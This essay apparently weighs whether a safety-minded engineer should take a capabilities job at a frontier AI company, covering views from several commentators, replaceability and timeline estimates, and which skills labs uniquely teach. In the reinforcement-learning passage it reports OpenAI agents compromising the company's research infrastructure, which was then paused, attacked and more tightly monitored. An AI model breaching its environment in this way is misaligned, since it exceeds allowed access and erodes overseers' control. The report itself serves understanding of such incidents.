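Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputed the argument from career capital. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said the organisation's guidelines on this were "very wrong". He thought it was reasonable to take a safety job at a company after checking that its safety work was legitimate and wouldn't advance capabilities. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shared his view of the danger to build the most capable models at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or influence.

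He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly advancing AI in the most dangerous way, and he asked listeners not to join them. He said almost anyone else who builds things with AI can learn a lot while contributing far less to the problem. He was also sceptical of career capital in general. He thought people with real skills can show what they have built and don't need a famous employer, and that years spent building a reputation tend to change a person's values.

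Mowshowitz's argument is stronger against joining a lab for the credentials than against joining one for the skills. A person can learn to build good products with AI at hundreds of companies, but very few of those companies train frontier models. Mowshowitz didn't say whether safety research needs people who know how to train them, so it's unclear whether the alternatives to working at a lab are good enough.

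Wiblin, who was interviewing Mowshowitz, replied that 80,000 Hours' position was only that "it's complicated", and that other people whose advice he respected thought it was insane not to take basically any role at a leading company. Mowshowitz called himself a moderate. He could imagine someone reasonably taking a position at Anthropic if they had investigated it for themselves and were ready to quit as soon as the company asked them to do something harmful, but he also knew reasonable people who would have nothing to do with any of these companies.

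Wiblin also suggested that safety researchers were making more progress than five years earlier partly because they had better models to study. Mowshowitz answered that people can't claim both that progress must wait for better models and that it is already going well. But both claims can be true if, between 2019 and 2024, models became good enough to make progress possible.

### Refusing the safety job as well

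Remmelt's complaints about the job board came from his broader view that even safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good. He thought safety researchers could never catch up while other engineers kept making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Like Rogero, he thought safety research also helps companies build and sell more capable models. Managers under competitive pressure can move researchers to other work, and a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

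One commenter replied that a company would fill the job anyway, with someone less skilled and less worried. The commenter thought this applied to capabilities jobs too, because engineers may see more of what a company is developing, and their colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's warning more easily than a fellow engineer's. Remmelt said he would rather the companies hired less talented people. He also thought it was a mistake to treat this purely as an individual decision, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the companies, a whole community would notice that something was wrong. He saw much of the benefit of abstaining as coming from others following, whereas Soares had argued that it helps even if nobody does.

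Joe Rogero, who works at MIRI, always advises engineers against joining frontier AI labs, according to Silicon Forward's *Why Joe Rogero Says No to Frontier AI Labs* (2025). He published his advice on 11 June 2025 and rejects every reason he has heard for joining. He doubts that a new employee could sound the alarm, since companies keep their most important information for senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. He thinks several safety-minded people have already tried to steer companies from inside and failed.

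Rogero used to accept that a job at a frontier company was the best way to learn machine learning. He changed his mind when a coworker pointed out how high the hiring bar was. He also says the companies have chaotic teams, high turnover and few opportunities for mentoring. He suggests policy work instead, or research at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. In the comments he says his advice is mainly for people choosing a career to make sure AI goes well.

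A critic under his post called this selective fatalism, arguing that if the companies had even a 20 percent chance of building safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), someone who raised it to 20.01 percent would have done an enormous amount of good. Another commenter pointed out that the job also does harm by bringing superintelligence closer, which leaves nonprofit researchers less time. Suppose those researchers would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem if they had enough time, either group's success would be enough, and the two chances are independent. The extra 0.01 percentage points at the company then help only in the 20 percent of cases where the nonprofits fail, a gain of 0.002 points. Lowering the nonprofits' chance does damage in the 80 percent of cases where the companies fail, so a drop of just 0.0025 points would cancel the gain.

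The result depends heavily on the 80 percent. If the nonprofits had only a 10 percent chance, the job would have to lower it by about 0.011 points to cancel the gain, more than four times as much. Much of the disagreement about safety jobs is therefore about whether people outside the companies could solve alignment, given time. The critic thought successful alignment would look like ordinary deep learning work and purely theoretical approaches were almost certain to fail, so the companies were a good place to do that work.

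Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, went further than Rogero and told everyone at the frontier companies to quit. But Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, accepted that the early advice to join made some sense, because the companies had resources that universities lacked and, while they were small, a few people might have shaped their culture. In 2016 she herself thought it was worth putting safety people into OpenAI. She thinks that chance was gone by the time ChatGPT came out, and that the worst effect of these jobs now is that they keep people quiet about the danger.

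Her post ended up with two points on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reply from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who called the advice overstated and probably harmful, got 52. He argued that working at a frontier company can give people deeper expertise and make the public more likely to listen to them. Some voters may have disliked her tone more than her advice, but clearly not all of the forum's readers had accepted the strictest view.

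| | Job training the next model | Safety job at the same company | Learning machine learning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka, 2022 | No | Yes at DeepMind, unsure about OpenAI | Not discussed |
| Soares, 2022 | No | Not ruled out, but not if it shortens timelines for the sake of parallel work | Not discussed |
| Remmelt, 2024 | No | No | Not discussed |
| Mowshowitz, 2024 | No at OpenAI or DeepMind; perhaps at Anthropic, on strict conditions | Yes, if the safety work is genuine | Yes |
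| Rogero, 2025 | No | No | Yes, away from companies trying to build AGI |
| Elmore, 2025 | No | No | Not discussed |

An engineer who followed any of these six could still have taken courses, reproduced papers or worked at a company far from the frontier. But she would almost certainly have given up the chance to help train one of the most capable models, which is the experience that would be hardest to get elsewhere.

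Joe Carlsmith conceded part of the case against working at AI companies in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help Anthropic decide how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and thought that a wiser world wouldn't let any company build superintelligence yet. But he didn't think this meant people worried about safety should stay out, because a person can do good at a company whatever its overall effect.

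In a footnote, Carlsmith wrote that parts of the AI safety community had been "overly purist" about the risk that safety-focused work would speed up capabilities, though he saw arguments on both sides. He was criticizing people who avoided safety work, not defending capabilities jobs as training. But learning was one of his reasons for joining an AI company. After almost seven years of studying AI risk from outside, he wanted to see how frontier development worked in practice and what his plans for alignment might be missing. *The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that Elmore's one-word response was "Sellout".

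## How can the harm of a capabilities job be weighed against the skills it gives?

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help decide how its model should behave, so he didn't have to answer this question. The engineer in the opening case does, because her offer is from the team that trains the next model. She has to ask how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of her, and whether what she learned would make up for that.

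### What eleven experts said

80,000 Hours asked a broader question of the 22 people it thought would know most about it: should someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe be open to roles that also advance capabilities? Eleven sent answers, which it published anonymously. Five thought such jobs were acceptable under certain conditions, four leaned against them, and two said it depended on the kind of work. These numbers don't measure opinion in the field, because 80,000 Hours had picked people it knew disagreed.

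Expert 1 made the most direct case for learning on the job. They wished the companies would slow down, but thought the skills a junior engineer gains probably do more good than her work does harm, even if capabilities work is fairly bad. They would probably have changed their mind if they were highly confident that it was extremely bad. They worried more about senior jobs such as fundraising, which speed up AI development a lot and teach little that a safety researcher can use. They also warned that people get comfortable, keep getting promoted and never get around to the most important safety work.

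Expert 4 thought nobody should be confident about whether the skills gained from a capabilities job outweigh the harm. More skilled people would improve later safety work, while shorter timelines would leave less time for alignment, for governance and for worried employees to reach influential positions. But if AGI came sooner, fewer companies might be able to build it. Expert 4 guessed that a capabilities job was worth taking as training if the person kept friends who worry about AI and went on reading about the risks, but not otherwise. These were precautions against value drift, which Expert 4 thought people shouldn't underestimate.

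Expert 10 thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up AI, since one engineer usually makes little difference, but wanted employees to question what the company was doing and stay able to leave. Expert 11 cared most about whether the first few companies to build transformative AI would trust one another enough to agree on rules. Expert 11 would accept a capabilities job for someone who noticeably improved that trust, for example by making one major company 1% less inclined to expect another to betray it. A junior engineer could hardly do that, and Expert 11 told people who couldn't judge whether they were helping to stay out of capabilities research.

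On the other side, Expert 3 gave much the same argument as MIRI. Expert 5 told people to find an employer that doesn't push the frontier and keeps its research secret. Expert 7 accepted some capabilities research that has large benefits of another kind, but told people to be sceptical by default.

The answers are less favourable to the engineer's actual offer than the count suggests. Expert 6, one of the two who judged by the kind of work, told people to avoid research on the main bottlenecks to AGI unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards, "even if there is a learning or career upside". Work on a frontier training team closely fits that description. If we add Experts 6 and 11 to the four who leaned against, six of the eleven would probably tell her to decline. Expert 2 discussed only safety work that overlaps with capabilities, so it's hard to say what they would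 tell her.

The survey shaped the 2023 review from 80,000 Hours, which takes its list of technical work to avoid almost word for word from Expert 6. The list includes "improved reduced-precision training", which means doing the arithmetic with fewer digits to save time. The review leaves out Expert 6's point that learning doesn't excuse such work, and its reassurance to junior staff is much closer to what Expert 1 said.

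### One engineer among thousands

Only Expert 8 estimated how much difference a single person makes. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would enlarge the group by one part in 6,000. If the whole group brings powerful AI a year closer every year, then a year of that person's work brings it about an hour and a half closer.

Expert 8 thought the benefits were likely to be much larger. In their view, the line between capabilities and safety is too fuzzy to guide most decisions, and safety researchers have kept taking up topics they once considered too remote, such as interpretability. The expert expected the same to happen with some of today's capabilities topics, so they wanted people worried about AI to spread across machine learning and bring back what they learned. They also thought safety researchers did much of their good by influencing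 their colleagues' norms.

The 6,000 figure is a poor measure of how many people are bringing powerful AI closer. Expert 6 didn't count most academic machine learning as work on the bottlenecks to AGI, and Mowshowitz put the number of people directly advancing AI in the most dangerous way at hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands. If it were 500, a year of average work by one of them would bring powerful AI 17 or 18 hours closer.

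Expert 9 objected to the idea of an average researcher. They described the field as small and its talent as extremely concentrated, with a few top researchers and engineers accounting for a large part of all progress. If, for example, a tenth of the people do half the work, each of them does five times the average, and everyone else does a little over half the average.

Expert 9's point should change the engineer's decision only if she has reason to think she is exceptional. If she has no idea which group she will end up in, her expected contribution is still exactly the average, because the small chance of being a star offsets the larger chance of being ordinary. A job offer from a frontier company is some evidence that she is exceptional, though most people who get one aren't stars.

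### Would someone else do the job anyway?

These estimates assume that the work wouldn't get done without her. In its early days, 80,000 Hours emphasized that someone else might do it. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have performed many of them, so the first has saved fewer than 100 lives. The same reasoning seems to excuse taking a harmful job, and 80,000 Hours sometimes used it that way.

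80,000 Hours took much of this back in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The replaceability argument shows that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If it is half as large, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying, though it mainly regretted that telling people they were replaceable might have put them off good jobs.

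Economists have a way to estimate the discount. When one more person offers to work in an industry, wages fall very slightly, some employers create jobs, and some other workers leave for different industries. In the simplest supply and demand model, the number of jobs added is

demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where the elasticities measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in wages. If both respond equally, one new engineer adds half a job. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the figure is close to zero where a licensing system fixes the number of places, as for British barristers, and close to one for very specialised employers that can't find enough suitable people.

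In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn argued that many firms hire everyone who meets a certain standard, so taking a job there doesn't keep anyone else out. A commenter replied that such firms must set the standard somehow and will probably raise it a little as more good people apply. Todd, commenting on the same post, put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

Frontier AI companies are probably towards the top of that range. In its 2024 review, 80,000 Hours said their high salaries and fast hiring suggest that a shortage of talent is substantially holding them back. It added that an engineer who gets an offer is probably better than whoever the company would hire instead. Her decision to take the job is offset if the applicant she displaces goes to work at a bank, but hardly at all if that applicant joins a rival AI company.

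Even so, moving from 0.2 jobs to a full job changes the harm estimate only fivefold, while the choice between 6,000 people and 500 changes it twelvefold, so the number of people matters more than replaceability. Replaceability also reduces the benefit of a later safety job, because another applicant might have done some of the good the engineer hopes to do, but people who use it to lower their estimate of the harm usually forget this.

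80,000 Hours also has a moral objection to excusing harmful work just because someone else would do it. Shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who thinks her work would be harmful but expects another applicant to take the job if she doesn't.

### Which work speeds AI up most

Expert 6 thought the most worrying work was making it cheaper to train large models that have a broad understanding of the world. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) can make every later training run cheaper, with much the same effect as buying more chips. If the company publishes the method or it leaks, rivals get the same saving. An engineer who builds a tool for summarising legal documents improves that product but doesn't make the next model better.

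Human effort can also improve training efficiency quickly. METR (2026) studied a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, a few days' pay for a good engineer. A trick that works on a small model may not work on a large one, but if it did, a 1% improvement would be worth $1 million on a $100 million training run.

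Expert 6 made exceptions for ideas that depend heavily on today's hardware or models, and for ideas that other people are about to have anyway. The expert thought most student projects don't end up mattering, so students should choose the ones they will learn most from.

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked scaling above fine-tuning and applications because it expected the main training run to contribute more to the next generation of models than the steps after it.

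A month after that ranking, OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Companies train these models to work through problems before answering, using a lot of reinforcement learning after the main run. Epoch AI found that the best score on an index combining many tests of ability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. It estimated that progress had nearly doubled in pace from April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models can't explain all of that speed-up, because its estimated start was five months before the first of them came out. Epoch AI also warned that the speed-up may be smaller in tasks where answers are hard to check. Still, an engineer who joined a reinforcement learning team in 2026 because work after the main run seemed less harmful would be relying on outdated advice.

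Building applications is further from the frontier, but the revenue helps pay for frontier development. In 80,000 Hours' May 2026 interview, Todd described a loop in which Anthropic and OpenAI increase their revenue about fivefold and buy five times as many chips. Because the chips have also improved, the companies get about ten times the computing power, which so far has brought in about ten times the revenue. Engineers behind a successful product share responsibility for this with salespeople and everyone else who brings in money, so each probably still does less to advance the frontier than someone who makes training cheaper.

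### Could going slower now make things worse later?

The reasoning so far rests on the assumption that all acceleration is harmful. The main argument against this assumption is based on hardware overhang, in which chips pile up while research is slow.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, whatever researchers do. If they take two years longer to work out how to automate AI research, they will have four times as many chips to run it on. Todd estimates that each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million AI researchers once automation becomes possible. A two-year delay would raise that to 40 million, leaving people less time to notice and fix problems before the models became much more capable.

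Expert 6 similarly argued that if companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is close. The world might then have longer with models nearly as capable as AGI, which would make alignment easier to study and give institutions time to adapt. But Expert 6 also noted that much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and that the field is growing partly for reasons unrelated to AI progress, so researchers could use extra time now as well as later.

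The argument also works only if the supply of chips grows at about the same rate whether or not AI improves, and Todd's loop suggests that it wouldn't. If better models bring in the revenue that buys the chips, slower progress means fewer chips and a smaller overhang. 80,000 Hours also noted that OpenAI had defended rapid development partly on these grounds while Sam Altman pursued large ventures to build more computing power. It thought this cast doubt on his sincerity but didn't refute the general argument.

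An hour lost now may do less harm than it seems, because it may also slow the last stage a little. But this effect seems much less likely to be strong enough to make the engineer's acceleration beneficial.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

Suppose that 10,000 researchers and engineers together bring powerful AI a year closer every year. The engineer joins them for two years as a junior, with half the average output, and half of her work would have got done without her. She brings powerful AI closer by

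0.5 × 0.5 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.00005 years,

or about 26 minutes.

Suppose she then has a 50% chance of spending five years in safety research, and that the job makes her 20% more productive there. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 5 × 0.2, or half a researcher-year. A field of 1,000 people does that much work in about 4.4 hours. The job therefore does more good than harm unless losing one hour before powerful AI arrives is worse than losing ten hours of the field's work.

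The factor of ten comes entirely from the sizes of the two fields. After the discount for replaceability, she adds half a researcher-year to each field, and the safety field is a tenth the size of the capabilities field.

| Change to the example | Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Gain, in time worked by the whole safety field | The job pays unless an hour lost costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 4.4 hours | 10 hours |
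| None of her work would have got done without her | 53 minutes | 4.4 hours | 5 hours |
| Only 500 people advance the frontier | 8.8 hours | 4.4 hours | 30 minutes |
| She has 20 times the average output at the company | 17.5 hours | 4.4 hours | 15 minutes |
| She has 20 times the average output at the company and in safety | 17.5 hours | 88 hours | 5 hours |
| She has one year to use the skill | 26 minutes | 53 minutes | 2 hours |
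| The job is her only way into safety research | 26 minutes | 26 hours | 60 hours |
| She gives up two years of safety work | 26 minutes | A loss of 13 hours | It doesn't pay |

A star at the company speeds up AI so much more than an average employee that the job looks bad, as Expert 9 would expect. But someone with 20 times the average output in capabilities work is likely to be very good at safety research too. If her talent carries over fully, the job is again worth taking unless one hour lost outweighs five hours gained. Exceptional ability is therefore a strong reason against the job only when it would be of little use in safety research.

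What she would do otherwise matters more. If she could start in safety research today, two years of average work there would be worth two researcher-years, four times what she can expect to gain from the capabilities job. As a beginner she might do only half as much, but that would still be twice her expected gain. Even if she were certain to move to safety afterwards, she would only break even, before counting any harm from acceleration. An engineer who has a decent safety offer should therefore choose it over the capabilities job.

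The benefit is much larger if no safety team would hire her yet and the job would change that. Without the job she would do no safety work, so the benefit is all the safety work she does in those five years, not just the extra 20%. This is probably the strongest argument for a capabilities job as training. It depends on her moving to safety work afterwards, and on safety teams valuing the experience as much as she expects.

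The harm from losing an hour is uncertain. If safety researchers lose only an hour of work at the field's current size, the skills gained easily outweigh the harm. But the hour may be lost from the end of the available time, when the field could be much larger. A field of 10,000 people would lose ten times as much work in that hour as a field of 1,000, and the advantage in the basic example would disappear. If the field grows because models improve, though, faster progress also brings that growth forward, so the loss is closer to an hour of work at today's size. Expert 8 thought losing time now mattered fairly little compared with being well prepared near the critical period.

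Expert 3, like Soares, thought that perhaps no amount of extra help could make up for the lost hour, because some of the research is serial. Expert 3 accepted that some alignment work would become much easier with an AGI to study, but thought other problems would still take so long that researchers had to start on them beforehand. Anyone who finds this realistic should refuse the job, regardless of the rest of the table.

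### What the example leaves out

In the example, progress depends only on people. But in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers asked about a scenario of faster research said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. If people are already waiting for chips, one more researcher adds less than a ten-thousandth to progress, and 26 minutes is too high. But someone who reduces the compute needed for training frees chips for everyone else. This engineer might do that, so the figure could be too low for her.

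The effects also spread beyond her employer. Progress at one company might encourage others to race, and rivals might learn its methods through publications or leaks. But 80,000 Hours points out that the companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's gains can hold back others.

The harm may depend on which company she helps. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than its contribution to racing and shorter timelines does harm, though he isn't sure, and he was about to start working there when he wrote this. If he is right, some of the harm in the table would be smaller for an engineer at Anthropic, or might even be a benefit. Habryka or Rogero would estimate a larger harm at any of the leading companies.

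The example also leaves out value drift, except in the 50% chance that she moves to safety at all. If the job makes her less worried about AI, she may stay and become a senior capabilities researcher. She would then spend ten or twenty years producing well above the average output, instead of two years producing half of it, and would do no safety work to offset the harm.

### Is there still time for the skill to pay back?

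The engineer may not have five years to use what she learns. In the May 2026 interview, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, the companies automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing gains and progress could stall for decades.

Todd was shocked to hear forecasters with good records put the chance of automated AI research in 2026 at about 10%. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at 60%. An engineer who starts a two-year job in December 2026 would finish at about that time, and if Clark is right, AI will probably be able to do the work she learned there.

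There is some evidence that AI research is already speeding up. Globaia reports METR's estimate from November 2026 that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. It also reports that by April 2026 METR had measured AI systems completing tasks of roughly 17 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR's tasks are mostly in coding and AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this his favourite benchmark because it tests the skills most relevant to AI improving itself. Those skills are also much of what a junior engineer would spend two years learning. Her training would still have some value, because people who can check the work of AI systems may become more valuable for a while. Todd says that engineers who review AI-written code are busier than ever.

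He also thinks people plan around the wrong date and should focus on when the best chances to help will end, since some of them may come after AGI. On The Cognitive Revolution, he suggested planning over five or ten years. He argued that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up the lost time in four or five years, so the year is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon.

That is slightly too optimistic. Four years at 20% above normal productivity are worth 4.8 ordinary years, so someone with exactly five years would do slightly better to start work at once. To break even, they would need to become 25% more productive. Two years of training would leave only three years of work and require a gain of 67%, but someone with ten years would need a gain of only 25% to justify the same training. Todd does say that many people can improve by more than 20%, and a beginner who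 can't yet do useful safety work gives up much less than a full year of output by training for a year.

For that reason, his advice depends on a person's career stage. An established researcher can't add much more career capital and can concentrate on the shortest scenario. A student may not be able to do much before 2029 anyway, and could have ten or even a hundred times as much influence after a decade of work, so it can make sense for her to bet on slower progress. The engineer is somewhere in between, because she can already program but no safety team has hired her.

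Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she will have only one year to use the skill after the job, and a 40% chance that she will have five. That gives her 2.6 years on average. In the basic example, her gain falls from 4.4 hours of the field's work to 2.3, and the job is worth taking unless losing an hour does more harm than gaining about five does good. Short timelines roughly halve the benefit, and they also make each lost hour more harmful.

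Short timelines are also a reason to choose faster ways to learn. 80,000 Hours now recommends a guide to moving into AI safety in three months. Over five years, three months of full-time study would make up for the time it took if it made the researcher just over 5% more productive afterwards, and it would barely speed up AI capabilities. With timelines this short, two years on a training team are hard to justify unless they teach her a great deal that she couldn't learn faster elsewhere.

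## Which skills can be learned only inside a frontier AI company?

An engineer can learn some skills relevant to frontier work without joining a frontier company, namely ordinary software engineering, running small experiments, and working on models whose weights are public. It is much harder to learn from outside how to train the largest models, run reinforcement learning on current ones, or change a model that huge numbers of people already use. Outsiders also usually can't know what unreleased models can do, however skilled they are.

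### What she can learn elsewhere

Safety teams have been asking for software engineers for years. In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt they had the same problem. He traced this need to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, safety researchers could do little except predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3 let them run experiments on a real system, but these required custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had prepared for that kind of work.

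Every engineer at Anthropic at the time had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. Jones told people to apply if they could write a substantial change to a major machine learning library, because he and his colleagues did very similar work all day. The best-known libraries are public, so anyone can practise on them.

Practice may not be enough. Jones had planned a second post on how to reach that standard, but found the subject much harder than he expected. In a reply to feedback, he said that he and other engineers had tried and failed to define great software engineering, and that they wanted "tacit, hard-to-specify skills and knowledge". People usually learn such skills from better engineers, which is a reason to join a strong team, but many strong software teams don't work on frontier models. 80,000 Hours suggests joining a big technology company or a promising startup.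 Petri, a tool that audits how a model behaves over a long exchange, is an example of safety work that needs this skill. It came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

The next skill is reproducing published research and running small experiments. Daniel Ziegler spent six weeks studying before he joined OpenAI's safety team. According to 80,000 Hours, he and his housemate read 20 to 30 papers but learned more from rebuilding a handful of the algorithms, each of which took two to ten days. They tried each one on a very easy game first. When it half worked, they looked for bugs and measured what it was doing before they adjusted the settings. They worked on one algorithm until it came close to OpenAI's own version. By the end, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into running code.

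Safety research still includes small experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for training methods that make a model less deceptive, less prone to flattery or harder to trick into breaking its rules. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.

A person can also learn a lot from a model whose weights (the numbers set in training) are public. She can fine-tune it, and she can look inside it, which the owner of a closed model doesn't usually allow. Interpretability researchers need this skill to find, for example, the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait such as flattery. They must be able to read and alter that activity, and an open model is enough for that.

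A result from a small model may not hold for the largest ones. The best methods Chen and colleagues found still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original, but frontier models are far larger than that. An outsider usually has to rely on the company to check whether her method works on one.

### What depends on the company's own models

If the engineer accepts the offer, the skill she would learn best is training at very large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the work as a chain. Researchers think of an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then add the ideas that worked to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. For safety, the important step is noticing during the run that a model has started to misbehave. Someone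 who has never watched a healthy run will probably struggle to recognise a bad one. She could learn to spread training over dozens of chips at a university or a smaller company, but few employers can afford the largest runs.

Reinforcement learning on current models is a separate skill, because the models now practise long tasks in software environments where they can run code. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran these environments for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. To do this well, they had to understand how the environments worked and how an agent might get out. They could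 have learned the algorithms from Ziegler's Atari games, but would have learned very little about securing these environments.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described another skill in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, that of making a model safer without making it worse in other ways. His company has to produce one set of weights for Gemini and run it on one serving system. The model must follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred requirements in all. Training changes that make Gemini safer may make it worse at something that nobody thought was related. Filters outside the model are easier to adjust, but they don't solve every problem. So the people who make a safety change have to show that it does no damage elsewhere, and Shah says this takes so long that the company can make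 only a few such changes at a time.

The last item on the list is more a matter of access than of skill. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on the model into more secure environments. It published an account on 6 September, but anyone deciding how to secure the model needed that information in August. This kind of knowledge goes out of date within months, so an employee who leaves for a nonprofit can't rely on it for long.

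A few outsiders do see some of the evidence inside these companies. METR's November 2026 study of how fast AI research was speeding up at Anthropic used evidence from inside the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's researchers therefore learned things that Anthropic did not let them share with readers.

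### A safety job teaches much of this too

A safety researcher may be able to learn these skills without joining the training team. Shah's staff learn what breaks Gemini by trying to make it safer. OpenAI wrote in September that it had moved safety work deeper into model development and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so its safety staff probably see more of the training process than they used to.

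The table gives a rough judgement of where she could learn each skill.

| Skill | Outside the frontier companies | Safety job at one | Capabilities job at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, small experiments, open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training at very large scale | Only on smaller runs | Partly, by testing and monitoring runs | Yes, on a training team |
| Reinforcement learning on current models | The methods, on smaller models | Partly, by securing and monitoring it | Yes, on a reinforcement learning team |
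| Changing a deployed model without breaking it | Similar problems in other large products | Yes | Yes, on some teams |
| Knowing what unreleased models can do | Rarely, mainly at evaluators | Yes | Yes |

If this is roughly right, the capabilities job has a clear advantage in only two rows. Someone on the training team would know in much more detail why a run failed, and might think of safety problems that a person who only monitors runs would miss. But an engineer with both offers would give up fairly little by taking the safety one. An engineer with only the capabilities offer, like the one in the opening case, would instead be comparing that job with what she could learn outside a frontier company.

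### What employers say they need

Shah told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas and that putting them into practice is harder. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", relative to those who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. He said this means more weight on software engineering and less on machine learning research. He still wants conceptual ability, research taste and machine learning engineering, because people who add a safety feature to a model also have to build good tests of whether it works.

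Shah's needs are close to those Jones had four years earlier, except that Jones needed engineers to build software for experiments and Shah needs them to get known improvements into a product. An engineer who has spent years changing a bank's payment system without interrupting payments may already have much of what Shah is looking for.

Jones had also noticed that engineers applied for the wrong jobs. Many assumed that researchers have the interesting ideas and engineers tidy up the code, so they applied for research posts and did badly on tests designed for researchers. He said Anthropic made no hard distinction between the two roles, because even a first prototype now took serious engineering. 80,000 Hours says that at some large companies the line between people who lead research and people who contribute to it has also blurred.

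Neither Jones nor Shah said applicants needed experience training frontier models, and some safety jobs have required even less. In 2018, OpenAI's safety team and MIRI were both advertising software engineering jobs that required no machine learning experience. 80,000 Hours suggested that applicants should be able to pass a Google software engineering interview. It has since seen some very able people switch from other quantitative subjects within a year.

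In November 2026, Anthropic invited applications for a paid residency in safety research. It wrote that, as models improve, the most valuable skill in AI research is increasingly the ability to set an agenda and "judge what is worth doing". The residency is for professors, technical founders and very senior engineers, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic was trying to attract people who are already good at setting direction, so it had a reason to say that this skill matters most. Its claim doesn't show that a junior engineer could do without the ability to build things.

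Frontier companies' job adverts are weak evidence of how much a small nonprofit would value experience training large models. A frontier company already has many people who can do this, so its safety team can ask a colleague. A small nonprofit without such people can't, and might value an applicant from a training team much more. The companies' adverts wouldn't show whether nonprofits did lack them.

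### How someone gets these skills without a capabilities job

An aspiring safety researcher could begin by studying alone. 80,000 Hours lists the course materials from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, as one place to start, and says they give a strong foundation for safety research and engineering. ARENA draws on a curriculum by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, and 80,000 Hours thinks that curriculum is probably very challenging without a mentor. 80,000 Hours also finds that many people struggle to learn independently. It suggests that anyone planning to spend more than about 100 hours reproducing papers first ask for feedback on which papers to choose, perhaps from the team they hope to join.

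*Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects similar advice, mostly from conversations at a conference in Oxford. She summed it up as "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reason was that newcomers need to correct their ideas quickly, which is easier with others.

Several programmes now pay people to do this.

- MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, is fully funded and takes applicants from around the world, according to Waudo (2026), in *MATS Residency Winter 2027*. Most of its mentors do empirical research.
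- LASR Labs in London offers 13 weeks of technical safety research and a £15,000 stipend (Kamuri (2026), in *LASR Labs Winter 2027 AI Safety Research Programme*, gives the terms).
- The ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000, as Saeed (2026), in *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027*, reports.
- Astra, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, funds fellows for five months, according to Isaac O (2026), in *Astra Fellowship 2027*.

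The two British stipends come to between £1,000 and £1,200 a week, far below what a frontier company would pay her, but that should be enough to live on, and she would be doing safety research within weeks of starting. In ten or thirteen weeks she wouldn't learn to run very large training jobs, but she could learn to design an experiment, get it working and explain the result to people who know the field, which is most of what an empirical safety team does.

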